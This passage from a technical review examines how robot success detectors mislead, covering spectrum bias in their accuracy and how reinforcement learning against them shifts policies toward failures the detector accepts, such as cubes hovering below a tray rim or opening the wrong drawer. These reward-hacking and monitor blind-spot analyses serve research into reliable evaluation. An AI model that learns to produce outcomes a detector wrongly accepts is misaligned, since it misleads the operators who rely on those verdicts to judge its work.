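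Simulations depend on their assumptions, but accuracy also varies with prevalence in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. When all 23 were pooled, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. Within a single meta-analysis, accuracy could shift by as much as 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence.

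Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated this analysis with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence quarter, the odds that a person with the disease would test positive were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that a person without it would test negative were 0.47 times as high. At that ratio, a test with 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 81% at high prevalence. The smaller analysis had found no consistent pattern for sensitivity, perhaps because it had too few studies. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data discussed the spectrum of patients as a possible influence on accuracy.

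Prevalence cannot cause these shifts directly. Sensitivity is measured only among people who have the disease, so adding healthy people to a study doesn't change it. Prevalence seems to matter because it varies with the mix of cases. A larger share of patients have the disease at a specialist clinic than at a family doctor's office, and the clinic's patients who turn out not to have it still looked enough like cases to be referred. Murad and colleagues add that errors in the reference standard could produce some of the association.

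Other researchers have compared study designs. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) extended earlier work by Lijmer and colleagues, who had found that studies with unrepresentative patients tended to overestimate accuracy. Rutjes and colleagues examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses and used the diagnostic odds ratio as their measure. This is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it:

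$$\text{diagnostic odds ratio} = \frac{TP/FN}{FP/TN}$$

Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. That much inflation would make a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity appear to have about 90% for both. But only five studies, from two meta-analyses, used this design, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation. The overestimate was severe in the meta-analysis of a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller in the meta-analysis of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

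Other evidence is similarly mixed. Case-control studies that did not pair severe cases with healthy controls had a ratio of only 1.1. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had a ratio of 1.5 (interval 1.0 to 2.1), but Lijmer and colleagues had found no average effect of non-consecutive enrolment. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that selection can bias estimates in either direction, since some researchers leave out complicated patients and others leave out obvious ones. When researchers chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, the odds ratio was half as high, possibly because the clearest cases never needed the test. In the review *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, leaving out the case-control studies barely changed the pooled estimates.

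These studies show that choosing convenient cases can greatly inflate a test's measured accuracy. They don't provide a standard correction, because the size of the error depends on the test and the cases chosen.

### Specificity as a weighted average

The error for a particular detector can be written down exactly. Sort the failures into types, such as missed grasps, drops and incomplete insertions. If $s_k$ is the share of type-$k$ failures that the detector rejects, and $w_k$ is the share of all failures that are of type $k$, then

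$$\text{specificity} = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The $s_k$ measure how well the detector handles each type of failure. The weights $w_k$ depend on the policy and its surroundings or, in a benchmark, on the choices of the people who built the benchmark. Sensitivity is likewise a weighted average over types of success.

The peg detector from earlier shows how much the weights can matter.

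| Type of failure | Share rejected | Weight in the benchmark | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg never enters the hole | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Peg stops at 8 mm | 84% | 15% | 40% |
| Peg stops at 9.5 mm | 60% | 5% | 40% |

The same detector has a specificity of 96% on the benchmark and 78% in use, so its false-positive rate is five times as high in use. If its sensitivity is 90% and the policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, 52% of the attempts it accepts would be true successes at the benchmark specificity, but at the specificity seen in use, 17% are.

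The size of the spectrum bias in specificity is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{benchmark}} - w_k^{\text{use}}\right) s_k$$

This is zero if the two mixes are the same, or if the detector handles every type equally well. If the benchmark omits a type of failure, that type has a benchmark weight of zero, so the score contains no information about it, however common it may be in use.

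The formula assumes that each $s_k$ is the same in the benchmark as in use. This assumption is safer when each failure type is narrow. For example, a detector may reject nearly all failures of the type "object in the wrong place" when the object is half a metre off, but few when it is one centimetre off.

### How FailBench chose its attempts

Navasardyan and colleagues considered this problem when they built FailBench, and they document their choices for each source. They criticise most earlier benchmarks for using constructed failures, which can carry traces of how they were made. A detector can then score well by recognising those traces.

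In their own benchmark, 848 of the 1,176 failures were unintentional and happened during policy rollouts or while a person was controlling the robot. Another 168 were deliberate, either performed by a person or scripted in advance. A further 100 came from sources that created failures after the recording, for example by editing a successful movement so that the arm ends up at the wrong object. The origin of the remaining 60 is undocumented.

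Constructed failures seem easier on average, though the evidence is thin. When the published scores are averaged by source, Gemini 3 Flash scores about 8 points higher on the four real-robot sources with constructed failures than on the six with natural ones, and Gemma scores about 10 points higher. The sources also differ in robots, cameras and tasks, any of which could explain the gap. These averages leave out REFLECT, whose scripted failures were hard for Gemini.

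The sampling within each source also sets the weight of each failure type. Navasardyan and colleagues often drew a fixed number of failures of each type, so that the most common type would not dominate. They took about eight failures of each of eight types from REASSEMBLE, such as aligning, twisting and releasing, and ten of each of three types from RoboFAC. This gives a fair view of each type, but rare types count as much as common ones. The specificity on RoboFAC's recordings is therefore an average that weights the three types equally, however often the robot makes each kind of mistake.

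PhAIL, by contrast, sampled failures by the kind of item the robot was moving, and 61 of the 67 were timeouts. A detector's specificity on PhAIL therefore mostly reflects how often it recognizes timeouts as failures.

Several of their rules remove attempts near the line between success and failure:

- From ArmnetBench, they dropped the rollouts that the operator had called "suboptimal".
- From Robometer, they dropped those labelled as partial progress.
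- From RoboReward's benchmark, which grades attempts from 1 to 5, they counted a 5 as success and a 2 or 3 as failure, and excluded every 4 as an ambiguous near-completion.
- From RoboArena, they took failures that had got about a quarter or half of the way through the task, and none that had almost finished.

They also inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Such rules are reasonable because a detector's verdict can't be marked right or wrong if nobody is sure what happened. But they remove the attempts that a detector is most likely to misjudge, and it still has to judge such attempts in use. In the peg example, removing the failures that stop at 9.5 mm from the mix of failures seen in use would raise the measured specificity from 78% to 89%.

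Other choices, such as using only the most successful policy from ArmnetBench, probably made FailBench harder. For RoboArena, the researchers paired each failure with a success from the same session, so a detector could not use the scene as a clue to the outcome.

They also aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures. From RH20T, for example, they drew 147 of the 838 available failures and 153 of the 11,633 available successes. The bias in specificity comes from which failures they included. Equal numbers don't in themselves cause it, since a random sample of the failures has the same expected specificity as all of them.

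### How RoboReward turns successes into failures

Natural failures are scarce in public robot data. Lee and colleagues built the RoboReward dataset mainly from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. They treated all the demonstrations as successes. They also used RoboArena, in which several laboratories ran policies on one type of robot and people scored how far each attempt got. RoboArena has natural failures but makes up only 16% of the training examples.

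To get failures on the other robots, they changed successful recordings in two ways. In the first, they kept the video and replaced the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on the shelf, which the video only partly satisfies, or to clean the pot, which it does not satisfy at all. GPT-5 mini described the video and planned alternatives at grades 1 to 4, and a smaller model wrote the instructions. In the second, they kept the instruction and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point, so that it ended with the job unfinished.

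GPT-5 mini then checked every example made in these ways and rejected those whose grade didn't match the video. One person also reviewed each test-set example and discarded it if the grade seemed wrong. The final benchmark has 2,831 examples, including 1,000 natural rollouts from RoboArena.

These checks make the labels more reliable, but they also affect which cases are included. The made failures that remain are those whose grade seemed clear when both GPT-5 mini and a person checked them, and the person saw GPT-5 mini's explanation before deciding. GPT-5 mini was also one of the 22 models tested, so this is close to the second fault that Ransohoff and Feinstein described. It came second overall, but on the natural rollouts it was slightly behind Qwen3-VL-8B, which came seventh overall. Its role in selecting the examples may account for some of that difference, though the larger GPT-5,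 which did not help select them, also did worse on natural rollouts.

To test whether the constructed failures helped, Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model with and without them. They measured the average distance between the predicted and true grades, so lower is better.

| Training data | Error on the full benchmark | Error on natural rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
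| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No made failures of either kind | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that natural failures from one type of robot are too narrow, and that a general detector needs artificially created ones. The full benchmark supports this, since including the artificial failures reduced the error from 1.450 to 0.845. However, they brought no improvement on natural rollouts.

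The two columns differ so much because the overall error weights 23 sources equally, which makes the 1,000 natural rollouts only about 4% of the score even though they are 35% of the examples. In the other 22 sources, Lee and colleagues created every failure artificially, by the same procedure as the training examples. A model can therefore improve its score by learning what relabelled and shortened videos look like.

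The comparison model was also at an unusual disadvantage. It was trained without manufactured failures, so every training video from those 22 sources had a grade of 5, and the model could learn to give a 5 to anything that resembled them. Its high error shows that training on successes alone is a bad idea. The benchmark contains no natural failures on those robots, so it can't measure how well either model would detect them.

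### The case for made failures, and its limits

Creating failures artificially is still useful because waiting for natural ones is slow and can damage equipment. Natural failures also come only from the robots and policies a laboratory has, whereas relabelling can produce failures for any robot with recorded successes.

Pairing the same video with one instruction under which it is a success and another under which it is a failure also tests whether a detector compares the outcome with the instruction, which natural failures may not test. A detector cannot get both right by judging only whether the movement looks competent. Not all made failures are easy, either. A grade of 4 in RoboReward means that the robot missed a single minor requirement, which puts the example close to the cut-off.

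A rare type of failure may not occur often enough in natural data to measure how well a detector rejects it. Researchers can instead stage a hundred examples, estimate $s_k$ for that type, and use the estimate in the weighted average with weights observed elsewhere. This works only if the staged examples are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

That condition is doubtful for many artificial failures. A relabelled video usually shows a robot skilfully doing something other than what the instruction says. From reading through errors, Navasardyan and colleagues had the impression that detectors catch such mismatches more easily than physical failures such as a slipped grasp. A shortened video imitates a real failure better, because it ends with the job unfinished, as a timeout does. But a robot that times out may have been stuck for the whole attempt, while the shortened video shows steady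 progress up to the cut.

Results with the larger RoboReward model are mixed. As the only source of reward, it improved a real robot arm's policy on two tasks, so it could recognise enough of that policy's natural failures to be useful. But it scored 6 points below the general model it was built from on FailBench, and it accepted all 30 of REFLECT's scripted kitchen failures as successes. Neither result isolates the effect of the made failures, because Lee and colleagues did not test a model trained without them as a reward source, and the FailBench comparison measures the effect of all the extra training.

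Even perfectly realistic artificial failures would not show how much weight to give each type of failure, which depends on how often a policy drops an object, jams a peg or runs out of time. Measuring these rates requires observing that policy, and they change as it trains.

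## Why does training a policy change a fixed detector's error rates?

A fixed detector would give the same verdict on the same recording throughout training, but its error rates can still change because the policy produces different recordings as it trains.

Training the policy changes the recordings the detector judges in three ways. Successes become more common. Ordinary learning removes some kinds of failure faster than others. If the detector supplies the reward, the policy also shifts towards whatever the detector accepts, including failures.

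A higher success rate changes only the predictive values, as in the earlier example where sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90%. The other two changes alter the mix of cases among the successes and among the failures, which changes the error rates.

### Failures that ordinary learning leaves behind

Consider a robot that puts pegs into holes. The rates below are invented for illustration, and the rest of this section uses them.

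| Outcome | Share at the start | Share the detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 80% |
| Obvious failure (the peg never reaches the hole) | 72% | 2% |
| Near miss (the peg stops just short) | 13.5% | 20% |
| Camera-hidden failure (the gripper blocks the view of a loose peg) | 4.5% | 90% |

Before training, the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 91%. Suppose first that a simulator supplies a perfect reward and the detector's output isn't used in training. Training cuts obvious failures to a twentieth of their original share of attempts, since even a rough aim avoids them, but only halves the share of near misses and hidden failures. The policy now succeeds 87% of the time. Near misses and hidden failures rise from 20% to 71% of all failures, so specificity falls to 73%.

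The detector now accepts 3.4 failures per hundred attempts, down from 8.2, but it misses 27% of all failures, up from 9%. Undetected failures are therefore rarer, but an operator can rely less on the detector to catch any given failure.

Training can change a fixed detector's error rates even when the policy does not exploit the detector. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot only on placements that the simulator had confirmed. A fixed detector accepted 50% of the failures in which the robot kept hold of the object, compared with 31% without training. More of the remaining failures had the object below the rim of a tray, where the camera could not see the gap beneath the object. One plausible cause is that the controller used the same height settings whether or not it let go, so learning the right height for successful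 placements also lowered the object in failed ones.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The weaker models often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger models tended to reason consistently from an early mistake. The experiment shows that stronger models can make errors that are harder to detect, but not how fast this happens as one model improves, because it compared different models and trained none of them against the judge.

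Training a policy does not always lower the detector's specificity. If the policy's remaining failures are dropped objects or timeouts, the detector may reject nearly all of them. Sensitivity can change too. In the language-model experiment, the judges accepted a slightly larger share of correct solutions from stronger models than from weaker ones.

### How the reward favours accepted failures

A short derivation shows how far rewards from the detector shift the mix of outcomes when training penalizes the policy for departing from its initial behavior. This penalty is common, and it helps preserve skills the policy already has, such as those learned by imitating human demonstrations.

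Let $p_k$ be the share of rollouts that end in outcome type $k$ under the starting policy, and $a_k$ the share of those that the detector accepts. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, $a_k$ is also the average reward for that type. Training looks for new shares $q_k$ that maximize

$$\sum_k q_k a_k - \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the shares have not changed and grows as they move away from the starting ones. The number η is the optimization strength. Near zero, the penalty holds the policy in place, while at high values the reward dominates. The solution is

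$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{\eta a_k}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta a_j}$$

Training therefore multiplies each type's share by $e^{\eta a_k}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the shares add up to one again.

We can check this by writing the objective in terms of the solution, $q^*$, which gives $(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*))/\eta$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$ and the divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, at $q = q^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give this argument for language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for an agent's whole sequence of steps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same result to robots trained on learned visual rewards in *CRITICHACK*.

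Differentiating the solution shows how the shares move as optimization gets stronger:

$$\frac{dq_k}{d\eta} = q_k\,(a_k - \bar a)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the share of all rollouts that the detector currently accepts. A type of rollout becomes more common if the detector accepts it more often than the average rollout, whether it is a success or a failure. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the equation for small training steps with a KL penalty, so it can also describe the path a policy takes during training.

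The detector's error rates follow from this equation. With $w_k$ again standing for type $k$'s share of all failures, the false-positive rate $F$ is the average of $a_k$ over the failures, and

$$\frac{dF}{d\eta} = \sum_{k \in \text{failures}} w_k\,(a_k - F)^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the acceptance rate across failure types. It cannot be negative, so in this model stronger optimization never lowers the false-positive rate, and the rate rises fastest when acceptance varies most across failure types. By the same calculation, sensitivity rises at a rate equal to the variance across success types. For example, a policy that sometimes finishes with its arm in front of the peg would learn to leave the peg in view.

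For the true success rate π, adding up the changes over all success types gives

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\eta} = \pi(1-\pi)J, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} - F$$

Success therefore increases while Youden's J is positive and decreases when it is negative. The factor π(1−π) slows the change when nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, find the same structure for a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. The growth of this tendency depends on the product of how often the model agrees, how often it does not, and a gap in reward between the two kinds of answer.

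J in this equation is the current value, which may be far from the value measured before training. It changes at a rate equal to the variance among successes minus the variance among failures. If a detector is fairly consistent on successes but inconsistent on failures, training against it reduces J.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula treats $a_k$ as fixed, so it assumes the policy can choose among outcome types but cannot favor the rollouts within a type that the detector accepts. If the policy can favor them, the types have to be defined more narrowly. In the extreme case, the policy learns to repeat exactly the kinds of rollout the detector accepted. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate then both approach 100%, and the success rate never falls but levels off at the starting positive predictive value, which is 49% in the peg example.

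It also assumes that the policy controls its outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that reweighting whole trajectories is exact only if an action always has the same effect. If a peg sometimes slips by chance, a policy cannot choose only the rollouts in which the peg holds.

A policy may also be able to replace an outcome with only some of the others. Luo and colleagues describe a robot that picks one of two cubes by its position. It stacks the wrong cube instead of the right one, so the prediction should compare the rewards for those two outcomes. The average reward over all rollouts would give the wrong prediction because it includes many in which the robot stacks nothing.

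Finally, the formula only multiplies the shares of outcomes that the starting policy already produces, so it misses any new outcomes that training creates. Luo and colleagues therefore treat it as a first approximation when they train a whole network. For one reward, the formula predicted a gain in success of 33 percentage points, about twice what training produced.

A perfect reward gives every failure the same $a_k$ of zero, so under this formula the mix of failures would not change. The shift that ordinary learning causes must therefore come from something the formula leaves out, such as some mistakes being easier to unlearn than others. Comparing a run trained on true outcomes with a matching run trained on the detector's verdicts could separate the two causes. Any fall in specificity in the first run comes from ordinary learning, and any further fall in the second comes from using the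 detector as the reward.

### A success rate that rises and then falls

In the peg example, the formula gives these results when the detector supplies the reward:

| η | True success | Obvious failures | Near misses | Hidden failures | Specificity | J | Rollouts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 72% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 91% | 0.71 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 27% | 9% | 24% | 60% | 0.40 | 56% |
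| 6 | 52% | 3% | 2% | 43% | 19% | −0.01 | 80% |
| 10 | 45% | under 1% | under 1% | 55% | 10% | −0.10 | 85% |
| 20 | 23% | under 1% | under 1% | 77% | 10% | −0.10 | 88% |

At first, successes and hidden failures both replace obvious failures, because the detector accepts 80% of successes and 90% of hidden failures, compared with 16% of all rollouts at the start. At η = 3, the true success rate has quadrupled, but hidden failures have grown fivefold and specificity has dropped by about 30 percentage points.

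Success peaks at 52% when η is about 5.9. At that point the detector accepts 80% of both the successes and the remaining failures, so J is zero. Nearly all the obvious failures have gone, and further training mostly replaces successes with hidden failures, which earn slightly more reward. Success falls while the share of rollouts accepted keeps rising. Using the detector to evaluate the policy as well would give a success rate of 88% at η = 20, when the true rate is 23%.

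Luo and colleagues describe the same two stages more generally. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Under strong optimization, the result depends on which outcomes have the highest rewards. A detector that ranks successes well above the typical failure can therefore still steer the policy toward a rare failure later in training if it ranks that failure above the successes.

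Testing the detector before training would give little warning, because only 5% of the starting failures are hidden. If the detector accepted 20% of these hidden failures instead of 90%, its starting specificity would be 94% instead of 91%, but success at η = 20 would be nearly 100% instead of 23%.

### When nothing goes wrong

If the detector accepts every failure type equally often, the variance across failures is zero and specificity stays constant. If the example's starting false-positive rate of 9.1% applied to every failure, the success rate would be 48% at η = 3, 89% at η = 6 and 99% at η = 10. Training can also succeed when acceptance rates differ. As long as sensitivity stays above the acceptance rate of every failure type, J remains positive and success keeps rising.

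Training is also safe if the policy cannot reach the failures that earn the most reward. Without hidden failures, success in the example would reach 91% at η = 6 and 99% at η = 10. Specificity would still fall, from 95% at the start to 82% at η = 20, because near misses would make up a larger share of the few remaining failures. A fall in specificity alone therefore doesn't prove that the policy has stopped improving.

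It is hard to be sure that a failure is unreachable. A failure that occurs once in a thousand rollouts has a 61% chance of never appearing in a sample of 500. Rarity mainly delays the problem. If the detector accepts a failure type slightly more often than successes, its share catches up with theirs when

$$\eta = \frac{\log(p_{\text{success}}/p_{\text{failure}})}{a_{\text{failure}} - a_{\text{success}}}$$

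For the hidden failures, this happens at η = 8. If they were a hundred times rarer at the start, it would happen at about η = 54, after success had peaked at 98%. Stopping near that peak would give an excellent policy.

Weak optimization can work for the same reason, even with a flawed detector. Stopping at η = 3 in the original example gives a success rate of 40%, four times the starting rate. But someone who relies only on the detector's verdicts cannot tell where true success peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule that prevented true reward from falling in every simulated case, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. Weak optimization also does not stop accepted failures from growing. In the example, hidden failures begin to increase as soon as training starts.

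### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

The fall in success after η = 5.9 is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Of the four mechanisms that *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists, the example is closest to the "extremal" one, in which optimization pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. The correlation between the detector's verdicts and the true outcomes is 0.58 at the start and becomes negative once hidden failures dominate. This can happen even if the policy has no information about the detector.

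*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more strictly. The measure must correlate with true reward under the starting policy, and optimizing it must leave true reward lower than at the start. In the example, success does not fall below its original 10% until η is about 30, so most of the decline happens before it counts as reward hacking.

The broader idea of performative prediction covers any case in which using a predictive model changes the data it has to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that result from its own use. For a success detector, the corresponding quantity is its error rate on rollouts from the policy it has trained. Testing the detector on the starting policy's rollouts does not measure this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste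 and colleagues, 2026) points out that such shifts can happen without anyone manipulating the model. For instance, if a navigation app sends many drivers down the road it predicts will be fastest, that road becomes congested and the prediction is wrong. The shift caused by ordinary learning differs because it would occur even if nobody used the detector's verdicts.

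## What have robot experiments measured during training?

Two studies from October 2026 tracked how a policy's failures changed during training, using a simulator to record what actually happened in each attempt. The detector had no influence on training in the main experiment by Guan and colleagues, but it supplied the reward in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Two other studies from 2026 found cases in which the predicted reward rose but the robot did not learn the task.

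### Fewer failures, but harder to see

Guan and colleagues simulated a robot arm that puts a 4 cm cube into a tray. An attempt succeeds if the cube lies still on the tray's floor and the gripper has released it. They focused on a failure they call a hover, in which the gripper is still holding the cube more than 6 mm above the floor at the end. The detector was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight vision-language model. It received the final image from a low camera in front of the tray and answered whether the robot had completed the instruction.

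The policy was a scripted controller with adjustable settings, such as how far to lower the cube and whether to release it. In each round, the robot made 100 attempts with settings drawn from a probability distribution. The researchers kept the settings of the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes and fitted the next round's distribution to them. They recorded the detector's verdicts but did not use them in training. For comparison, they ran one version that never updated the distribution and another that refitted it to all attempts, successful or not. Each version ran with 20 random seeds, giving 10,000 attempts per version over the five rounds they analysed.

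| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the detector accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on true successes cut undetected hovers by more than four fifths, even though the share of hovers that the detector accepted rose by 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). That increase is based on the 175 hovers that remained after training, 4 to 15 per seed.

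These rates cover only hovers. Accepted hovers alone made up 15% of all failures without training and 29% with it, so the detector's overall false-positive rate was at least that high in each case.

### What the tray's rim hides

The tray's rim stands 2 cm above its floor. The front camera shows the gap under a cube held above the rim, but the rim hides the gap under a cube held lower, so that cube looks as if it is resting in the tray.

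The detector accepted 86% of the untrained policy's hovers below the rim and 6% of those above it. For the trained policy, it accepted 90% and 5%. These rates barely changed, but the mix of hovers above and below the rim changed a lot. Applying the untrained policy's two rates to the trained policy's mix gives an expected acceptance rate of 48%. The actual rate was 49%, pooled across all seeds.

The researchers also tested the effect of height directly. In 40 scenes, they had the robot hold the cube at two heights above the rim and two below it, with the gripper either centred or slightly to one side. The detector accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. The result depended heavily on the camera angle. With the camera directly overhead, the detector accepted none of the hovers below the rim, and with a level side view it accepted 16. With an oblique view,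 it accepted all 160, plus 85 of those above the rim. A second camera would therefore help only if it showed the gap.

Guan and colleagues had not found this problem when they tested the detector's accuracy before any training. They used staged failures, and every staged hover over the tray was above the rim. The detector accepted none of the 32 hovers in the main test set, so they classified this combination of detector, task and camera as having no blind spot. When they later let the detector choose the training examples in the same setting, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

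### How far the result generalises

Refitting the distribution to all attempts, without selecting successes, raised the acceptance of hovers by 10.3 points, more than half of the total increase. Selecting true successes added another 8.6 points (interval 1.4 to 15.8). The controller initially drew heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm, but the fitted distribution was log-normal, which favours low values. This change of shape alone would raise the share of commanded heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%.

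The update rule also capped the probability of releasing the cube at 98%, and training on true successes reached this cap in every round after the first. The policy therefore kept holding on to the cube in about 2% of attempts, regardless of further training. Because the height settings were shared, it held the cube at heights learned from successful placements. Without the cap, training might have eliminated hovers.

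Guan and colleagues say that isolating these causes would take further experiments, such as removing the cap or giving held cubes their own height settings. A neural-network policy might not link the two heights, but their single pilot run with one produced too few hovers to tell (3 among 132 failures). They designed the final version of the main experiment after seeing earlier results, and it covers one detector, one task and one camera. It shows that a fixed detector can miss a larger share of failures after the policy is trained on correct labels, but not how common this is.

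### Letting the detector choose the training examples

In a separate experiment, Guan and colleagues used a detector's verdicts to select training examples, in eight combinations of detector, task and camera. They tested whether it matters which failures a detector accepts, or only how many. As a control, they shuffled the verdicts in each round, separately among the true successes and the true failures. This kept the number of errors in each round the same but made every failure in that round equally likely to be accepted.

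The largest difference came from a smaller detector, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the tray task. After training on the detector's real verdicts, 15.4% of the final attempts left the cube on the table behind the tray, compared with 1.2% after training on shuffled verdicts. The final success rates were 76% with real verdicts and 93% with shuffled ones. Four of the eight combinations showed a clear increase in the failures under study, and the other four were inconclusive. Each combination had only five seeds.

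The theory in the previous section predicts such a difference, because shuffling removes the variation in acceptance rates between failure types. Two detectors with the same sensitivity and specificity can therefore lead to very different policies when used for training.

The researchers also tried two ways to make the selection safer. When the detector had to confirm each acceptance from a second camera, final success was between 94% and 97% in all eight combinations. A stricter cut-off was less reliable. In one stacking setting, the detector with the stricter cut-off accepted only about a third of the successes in the staged test set, and final success fell from 91% to 73%.

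### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues used the detector's output directly as the reward. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot did not succeed and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

The policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts in each run. The reward came from Robometer's estimated probability of success, RoboReward-8B's grade, or Robometer's published training recipe, which also rewards partial progress. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

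| Reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in every Robometer run. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the simulator's reward did, with a margin of error of 3.8. Three further runs with each reward brought the estimate to 8.3 points. The runs differed only in their reward, so the reward caused the difference. The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so anyone tracking only that rate would have concluded that training was working.

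The researchers repeated the experiment with a second starting policy, which had already been trained on learned rewards, and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had originally failed for reasons other than a wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

### Why the AUROC looked good

On the first starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which many developers would accept. But the AUROC was only 0.539 when the comparison was between successes and wrong-object failures, where guessing would give 0.5. Like specificity, the overall AUROC is a weighted average over types of failure. The policy's 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so

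$$0.850 = \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914$$

In most of the other failures, the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily ranked them below the successes. There were so many of these failures that the overall AUROC hid Robometer's poor performance on wrong-object failures. In the experiment with the second starting policy, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC was 0.813.

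Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction and scored the same recordings again. With "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores dropped close to zero, so Robometer's scores did depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened, but its scores depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

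In 4,464 attempts by other drawer policies, Robometer gave a score above 0.6 to 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. If these rates also held for the main experiment, training against Robometer would have raised its false-positive rate from 17% to 32%, because wrong-object failures grew from 17% to 34% of all failures. The positive predictive value would have stayed just under 50%, even though the policy succeeded far more often.

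### How much of the shift came from the reward?

The drawer experiment can separate the two causes of the shift because it has matching runs trained on the simulator's true outcomes and on Robometer's scores. Wrong-object failures grew from 17% of all failures to about 23% in the runs trained on true outcomes, mainly because other failures became rarer, and to 34% in the runs trained on Robometer's scores. Ordinary learning therefore accounts for roughly a third of the shift and Robometer's scores for the rest, although the margins of error make this split approximate.

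The main tray experiment measures only the shift without exploitation, and undetected hovers became rarer during it. But training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-object failures from 14% to 25% of attempts.

Neither result establishes how large the shift would be for another robot. The two studies cover a few short tabletop tasks, and all training took place in simulation.

### Predictions made before training

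The rule from the previous section compares an outcome's average reward with that of the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average reward of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts that they will become more common. It predicts the same for successes, which averaged 0.64. Luo and colleagues made this prediction after training, so it shows only that the theory fits the results.

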